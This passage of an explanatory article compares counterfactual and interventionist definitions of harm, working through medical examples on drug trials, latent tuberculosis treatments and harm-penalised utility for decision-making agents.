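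The definitions do conflict in one of the counterexamples. A soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. Under the definition based on actual causation, the officer harmed the soldier, because the first sniper did not shoot, and if that fact is held fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. Under the formula, the officer did no harm.

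The groups also disagree about the two treatments. In a separate paper, Beckers and colleagues measure the amount of harm. Richens and colleagues restate this measure as comparing each result with the best result any available action could have achieved. By this measure, treatment 1 also causes harm, because treatment 2 would have saved some of the patients who die under treatment 1. If every patient counts equally, the three hidden traits imply a harm of 16% for each treatment, so the measure wouldn't distinguish them.

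### Harm without counterfactuals

Other researchers doubt that medicine needs either definition. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, describe an alternative that they call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. A trial can measure this difference directly. Both treatments in the main example raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither is harmful by this definition.

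Sarvet and Stensrud argue that this is closer to how medical ethics works in practice. Doctors fulfil their duty to avoid harm by following accepted standards of care, which clinical trials often establish. A treatment can meet the standard even if it kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, as long as it saves at least as many.

Theorem 4 doesn't contradict this position because it concerns only counterfactual harm. Expected utility is a factual objective, and an agent that maximises it using up-to-date success rates never causes interventionist harm.

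Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl disagree with the interventionists more directly. They call a counterfactual approach "vital for effective decision-making policies" in a commentary quoted and answered in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024). Their example is a drug for a deadly disease. A trial finds that the drug reduces deaths among men by 28 percentage points, and researchers also have records of men who chose whether to take it. Combining the two sources, Mueller and Pearl conclude that 21% of men would die with the drug but survive without it, which the trial alone does not show.

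Sarvet and Stensrud reply that the records show which treatment each man would have chosen, an ordinary variable that Mueller and Pearl left out of the interventionist analysis. Their figures imply the following results for every 100 men.

| | Men | Deaths if all take the drug | Deaths if none take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would choose the drug | 70 | 21 | 70 |
| Would avoid it | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| All | 100 | 51 | 79 |

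The bottom row comes from the trial. The 21 and the 9 come from records of how many men die when they get the treatment they choose, and subtraction gives the other two figures. For example, if 51 men die when everyone takes the drug, and 21 of them would have chosen it, the other 30 would have avoided it. So the drug raises deaths from 9 to 30 among men who would avoid it, and an interventionist can see this without asking what would have happened to any particular man. The table also shows that only 30 men in total will die if doctors let them choose.

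Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two analyses always agree in this way when the treatment and the outcome each have two possible values. Trial data can establish that a treatment kills people who would otherwise have lived, but only if it raises the average death rate. When the data also include patients' own choices, they can establish this only if the treatment raises the death rate among those who would choose it or among those who would avoid it. So in these two-valued cases, harm can be detected without a counterfactual analysis.

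However, an analysis "detects" harm here only if the data prove that the harm is above zero. Treatment 2 kills 10% of patients who would have lived, but it lowers the overall death rate, so neither analysis would detect this harm in trial data. The proof is therefore compatible with the claim by Richens and colleagues that treatments with identical data can differ in harm.

### Three treatments in a circle

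Sawant and Stensrud (2025) raise a different objection in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They argue that minimising counterfactual harm can lead to inconsistent choices, and illustrate this with three invented options for patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease.

| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
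|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant infection | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cure with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cure without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

If each outcome's number is its utility, all three options have an average utility of 3.5. But suppose a doctor compares two options at a time and switches if at least as many patients would gain as lose. Strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, so the doctor switches to them. Weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones, so the doctor switches again. But between 67% and 83% of patients are worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment, so the doctor switches back to no treatment.

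The circle is a problem for any rule that counts how many patients are worse off. Sawant and Stensrud say it arises because such a rule treats small and large losses alike. Moving from no treatment to strong antibiotics saves some patients from death, while the next step only spares some patients side effects.

The objection doesn't apply to the harm-penalised utility, although Sawant and Stensrud cite Richens and colleagues among the sources of the definition they criticise. The formula takes the size of each loss into account and compares every option with the same default. Each option therefore gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. Resetting the default to the current treatment after every switch wouldn't create a cycle either. The current treatment causes no harm compared with itself, so the agent switches only if another treatment has higher expected utility. Because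 every switch raises expected utility, the agent can never return to the treatment it started with.

In this example, the harm-penalised utility has the opposite fault, because it favours whatever is already in place. All three options are equally good on average, but switching from any one to another would harm some patients. A hospital that started with weak antibiotics would therefore keep them, and one that started with no treatment would never treat anyone.

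Interventionist harm always gives a consistent ranking, but that ranking depends on the utilities. If the six outcomes have values of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. If the values are 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking of treatments is reversed. Both scales put the outcomes in the same order, so someone still has to decide how much better each outcome is than the next.

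### What avoiding harm can cost

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether a death that a doctor causes should count for more than a death that a doctor fails to prevent. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that if policy-makers give the deaths doctors cause extra weight, more people will generally die. This happens in the main example if treatment 2 is the only one available. Its harm-penalised utility is 0.8 − 0.1 × λ, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so the agent withholds it when λ is above 3. Then 50 of every 100 patients die instead of 20, because withholding the treatment spares the 10 it would have killed but loses the 40 it would have saved.

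Data can't settle whether this is right, because the disagreement is about values. But avoiding harm doesn't always involve such a sacrifice, and Theorem 4 concerns only harm that an agent could avoid without losing any expected utility. When both treatments are available, choosing treatment 1 avoids the harm without losing any more lives on average, however small λ is.

Sarvet and Stensrud object even to this use of counterfactual harm, because nobody can check it. A hospital could never confirm from its results that switching to treatment 1 had reduced harm. A doctor who knows how the two drugs work still has a reason to prefer treatment 1, but that reason comes from pharmacology. A reward model trained only on which patients survived would lack that information.
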